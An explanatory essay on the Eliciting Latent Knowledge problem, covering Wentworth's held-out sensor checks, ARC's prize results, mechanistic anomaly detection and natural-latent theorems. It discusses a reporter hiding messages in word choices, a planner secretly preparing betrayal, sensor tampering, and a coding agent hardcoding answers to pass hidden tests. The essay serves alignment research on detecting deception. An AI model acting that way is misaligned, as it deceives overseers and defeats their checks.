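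A rule for how diamonds roll isn't enough to predict whether a thief gets through a side door, so the recovered model would also have to include locks, tools and the thief's decisions. Running that model would take computation that the predictor had avoided by being selective about what it computed, but ARC wanted a model that answers questions at about the speed of the original. Wentworth presented the idea as speculation.

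Adam Shimi, who worked on these cases with Wentworth, drew a more worrying conclusion in *Is ELK enough?*. If the predictor skips facts it doesn't need, even a direct translator can mislead. Asking about the diamond fails when the false feed is permanent, and asking about tampering may also fail when the plan builds a smarter second AI. Shimi compared predicting that AI to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can't predict the moves but can predict that you will lose. Asking whether the plan builds an AI capable of tampering could help, but Shimi worried that there would always be another case that needed another question. He claimed only that such predictors were possible and efficient, not that they were likely, but that is enough to matter in a worst-case analysis.

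A commenter replied that ARC's guarantee covers only what the model knows. A model that doesn't know where the diamond is may give a false answer, but it also can't use the diamond's location against its owner. Shimi answered that the planner is separate from the predictor and could prepare a betrayal without the predictor knowing.

The commenter thought that a completely separate planner was doomed from a worst-case point of view, because it has information about how and why it chose a plan, while the predictor receives only the plan. Plagiarism poses a similar problem, since it is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text. The commenter preferred a single network in which the predictor, planner and reporter share most of their computation, so that the reporter has access to whatever the planner uses. Shimi agreed that his examples wouldn't really apply to that design. He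 then described his post as basically a hardness result for ELK without access to the planner, and added that ARC never says in its report that such access is necessary.

The shared network addresses a deceptive planner but not an outside thief, whose reasoning happens outside the network. The thief can also exploit facts the system lacks, so the system's own inability to exploit them offers little reassurance. Christiano and colleagues discussed a related danger, attackers who manipulate people's values. They thought the most likely situation might be that an AI can reason about an attacker in general terms without foreseeing any particular move. Their proposed defence requires the AI to estimate how things would have gone if the attacker had acted differently. They hoped that general reasoning would let it do this, which they called "plausible but far from certain".

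## From ARC's prize results to the evidence of 2026

The contest drew 197 proposals. In March 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* had already announced $70,000 for proposals that arrived before 14 January. Wentworth is on neither list of winners, but ARC did not name the recipients of honourable mentions. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* doesn't mention an entry, and there is no known record of one.

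### What earned a prize

ARC required a winning proposal to survive every listed counterexample. Proposals in the most crowded category rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which had to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. An honest description of the room ought to help the second AI, but a reporter could also give false answers and pass information through its choice of words, with one phrasing standing for 1 and another for 0. ARC thought such channels are essentially always available, so a proposal that failed this way earned only an honourable mention.

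Some entrants closed the channel by restricting the reporter to a few answers and requiring those answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat these proposals, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides its message in facts people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. This was a new pessimistic assumption about the world, so these entrants won prizes.

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, is the only prizewinner listed under an idea that bears directly on screens. Suppose a thief makes repeated attempts to put up a screen, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the whole movement fits between two frames of video. The direct translator's answer is always that the diamond is gone. The human simulator's answer is the same while the moving screen is visible, but changes to "safe" on the first attempt that the camera misses, although that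 attempt hardly differs from the one before.

One could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state barely changes. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so the penalty would also apply to the direct translator, whose answers would jump too.

Near the end of the results, the Alignment Research Center devoted two sentences to proposals to add sensors, randomise them or make them harder to tamper with. It referred readers to its earlier counterexamples and said it was generally interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering.

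Neither of Wentworth's checks would have won a prize by this standard, because one trick can fool every held-out sensor and a live picture of the real diamond passes the flaw test. But most of the prizewinning ideas were attempts to stop a reporter from becoming a human simulator, a problem Wentworth avoided by having no reporter. ARC also warned that a proposal's failure to win a prize was not a consistent signal of its value.

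### Looking for an abnormal cause

Later in 2022, ARC took up a question much closer to Wentworth's in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It starts from episodes in which the diamond appears on camera because it is actually there. It proposes finding an explanation of how the predictor's internal computation produces the forecast that the diamond will appear, then checking whether the same explanation still applies to a new plan.

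This could catch fakes that pass Wentworth's flaw test. Normally the diamond's atoms stay in place because nothing disturbs them enough to move them. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy that matches it atom for atom, that explanation no longer applies, because somebody moved the atoms and then rebuilt the arrangement. The two cases give the same forecast for different reasons, and the method examines those reasons. It requires the predictor to represent the swap.

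ARC suggested trying the method on a toy vault. A robot has 200 steps to push rocks and a diamond around a grid before a robber wakes up. Two cameras record colours and a pressure plate measures weight. The robot can trap the robber, or it can arrange for diamond-coloured objects to end up in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate. Holding out a whole kind of data fails here, because the robot can fool the plate as well as the cameras. ARC expected that simply training a detector would work in a world this small, and hoped that a solution based on explanations would also work in harder ones.

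The main obstacle was that ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. Another was that unusual events can be harmless. In a former ARC researcher's 2025 example, a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI shoots them down before they leave the vault. If the training episodes contained no such robots, the diamond is still in the vault for an unusual reason, and the method may raise a false alarm. The researcher expected that even an unfamiliar drill might trigger one.

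ARC's proposed remedy, which resembles Wentworth's cross-check, is to delete part of a plan and see what the predictor then forecasts. If the plan actually protects the diamond, removing a step may let the thief succeed, but all the cameras will still agree. Removing a step from a plan to fool two cameras may leave one showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal.

In the invented vault with four plans, this would expose the pair of screens that Wentworth's check missed. It would not expose the single distant screen, because without that screen both cameras show an empty pedestal. It would also wrongly flag an AI that protects both cameras from a thief who tries to tamper with them. Deleting half of that protection lets the thief reach one camera, so the two disagree. ARC had no solution to that case in 2025.

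Experiments on detectors of this general kind have given mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that detectors could separate normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks tested. They thought the methods might be good enough where little is at stake.

By mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mostly stopped working on anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, lists it as optional and "mostly on the back burner". Nobody had turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC was instead working on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, partly to calculate how often the network would do something catastrophic.

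### Criticism of the natural abstraction programme

The flaw test was a substitute for calculating F(X), the summary of what the frames share. In 2022, F(X) still mixed the diamond, the wall and the lighting together. Wentworth planned to separate them by redrawing some variables more often than others, which can work only if the information about each thing is mostly in particular variables. For example, redrawing the odd-numbered pixels more often separates nothing, because the diamond and the wall both cover odd and even pixels. Wentworth suspected that he would need yet another formulation of the theory.

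Three researchers who reviewed the programme in 2023 found a more basic problem, which is that F(X) depends on how you divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If the variables are the particles' positions, you can work out the side from either one, so that information is redundant. If the variables are their centre of mass and the distance between them, you can work out the side only from the centre of mass, so the information is no longer redundant, even though the physical situation is the same.

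Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours one way of dividing things up. No mind receives sense data with five distant places scrambled together. The reviewers weren't convinced, since physicists use centres of mass all the time.

They also objected that information theory doesn't account for how a mind stores information. A predictor could hold a long description of the diamond in a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. By the usual measure, the code would contain everything about the diamond, yet nobody could read it. Wentworth agreed and said his main work for the past month had been on how abstractions are represented. The objection is serious for ELK because the vault's owner needs a translation that can be computed in a reasonable time.

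Wentworth also accepted that too many of his theorems concerned infinite limits. A gear's speed matters to the rest of the machine but makes no difference in other galaxies, which the limit of infinite distance includes. Another critic, who shared Wentworth's hopes for the theory, could find no version of a central theorem that applied to finitely many variables, and so none that covered ordinary things like windows.

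The lack of experiments was harder to answer. In 2021 Wentworth had announced a project to test the hypothesis, but two years later there had been no major test. He mentioned some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and said he was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than produce results that were easy to defend.

### When a concept must be recoverable from another model

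Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem that needs only two observed variables and tolerates approximation. It concerns two models that make the same predictions but may explain them with completely different hidden variables, or "latents". Applied to the vault, the two observed variables could be the early and late footage, and the two models could belong to a person and the predictor. The theorem uses three conditions:

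- *Agreement on observables*: both models assign the same joint probabilities to the early and late footage.
- *Mediation*: once you know the latent, the early footage tells you nothing more about the late footage. The latent accounts for everything they share.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the latent from the early footage alone, and also from the late footage alone.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. If the person's latent Λ is natural, it must be a function of any latent M that mediates in the predictor, however alien M may be. In the exact case the argument is short:

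1. By redundancy, Λ = f(Early) = g(Late) for some functions f and g. Because the models agree on the footage, this also holds in the predictor's model.
2. Fix the value of M. Early and Late are now independent, so f(Early) and g(Late) are independent as well.
3. But f(Early) and g(Late) are always equal, and two variables that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant.
4. Λ therefore cannot vary once M is fixed, which means that M determines it.

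The converse also holds. Suppose the person's latent mediates, and the person wants a guarantee that it is a function of whatever mediating latent the predictor uses. The predictor might use the whole of the early footage, which trivially mediates because, once it is known, the late footage can add no information about it. The person's latent must then be a function of the early footage alone. The predictor might instead use the whole of the late footage, so the person's latent must also be a function of the late footage alone. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition, so among latents that mediate, only natural ones have the guarantee.

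For example, suppose both stretches of footage of the ten-flaw diamond show all ten flaws, along with some noise unique to each stretch. Suppose also that the thief may be relaying a perfect live picture of the stolen diamond.

| The person's latent | Mediation | Redundancy | Must be a function of the predictor's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Five of the flaws | No | Yes | Yes |
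| All of the early footage, including noise | Yes | No | No |
| Ten flaws, plus whether the diamond is still in the vault | Yes | No | No |

The guarantee holds for the second row because the four steps use only the redundancy of Λ. A person who has noticed just five flaws can still count on finding those five in the predictor's latent.

The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions fail slightly. The uncertainty about Λ that remains once you know M is then at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median result of each batch. Knowing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, which is the redundancy error. The mediation error is zero because the flips are independent given the bias. Knowing the bias therefore leaves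 at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

In the vault example, the theorem limits what a breaker can do by giving the predictor strange concepts. As long as those concepts account for what the early and late footage share, they contain information about the diamond's visible flaws. But the theorem does not limit how much computation it takes to extract that information, so the 2023 objection about unreadable codes still stands.

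It also gives no guarantee about where the real diamond is when the fake is perfect. If theft and safety are equally likely and the late footage looks the same either way, the footage leaves one full bit of uncertainty about whether the diamond was stolen. That is the maximum for a yes-or-no question, so the redundancy condition fails as badly as it can. More generally, a natural latent over the footage can by definition be read, in principle, from the footage, but the goal of ELK is to learn what the footage doesn't show.

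Held-out sensors can help a little here. Suppose a scale under the pedestal and a vibration sensor in the floor would each reveal a theft. The two readings then carry redundant information about whether the diamond is gone, and any latent that explains why they agree must contain that information. But the owner could also get the answer from the predictor's forecast for either sensor, which is Wentworth's original check.

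Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the two observed variables are independent given some quantity that you can calculate from either of them. Wentworth and Lorell note that even when one exists, people must work out which words refer to which latents over which parts of the world.

One later result makes natural latents easier to look for. A "stochastic" natural latent satisfies a looser redundancy condition and may include irrelevant randomness, such as a coin flip attached to the ten flaws. Stochastic latents are relatively easy to find in data, because you can search for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate one without the added randomness exists too. One step was invalid,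 and a new proof appeared on 11 August 2026. The theorem about translation did not depend on the invalid step.

The theorem alone does not separate the diamond from the wall, because it treats everything the two stretches of footage share as a single latent. Condensation, a related theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, allows a separate latent for what each group of observed variables shares. It scores a model by how little information the model needs to describe each group. Two models with perfect scores must agree about each latent taken together with the latents for all larger groups that contain its group. A 2026 comparison of the theories showed that Wentworth and Lorell's result about agreement between natural latents is a special case of this one.

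Condensation might therefore separate some of what Wentworth's summary mixed together. If the observed variables are small patches of each frame, the diamond and the wall occupy different groups of patches and can have different latents. They still end up in the same latent if the variables are whole frames and every frame shows both. The result depends on the choice of variables, as the reviewers complained in 2023. Perfect scores also require each patch to reveal every latent that affects it, which is unlikely in real video.

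### Hidden tests for coding agents

A hidden software test is the nearest everyday equivalent of a held-out sensor. A coding agent, an AI system that writes programs, can run some tests while it works, and the developer hides others. Suppose the task is to write a program that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the visible tests cover 2023 and 2024. An agent could pass them with a program that answers "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year, but a hidden test for 2028 would expose it.

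But suppose the agent writes out the answers for every year from 2000 to 2099. The program then passes any hidden test from that century, even though it contains no general rule and has no answer for 2100. The hidden tests don't expose the shortcut because they are too similar to the visible ones, just as one distant screen can fool two cameras on the same ceiling.

The analogy is limited because a hidden test runs the finished program and records what it does, while Wentworth's check depends on how accurately the predictor forecasts the held-out sensor's readings. A developer can also discard a bad program and start again, but an owner who waits to see what the held-out camera records may already have lost the diamond.
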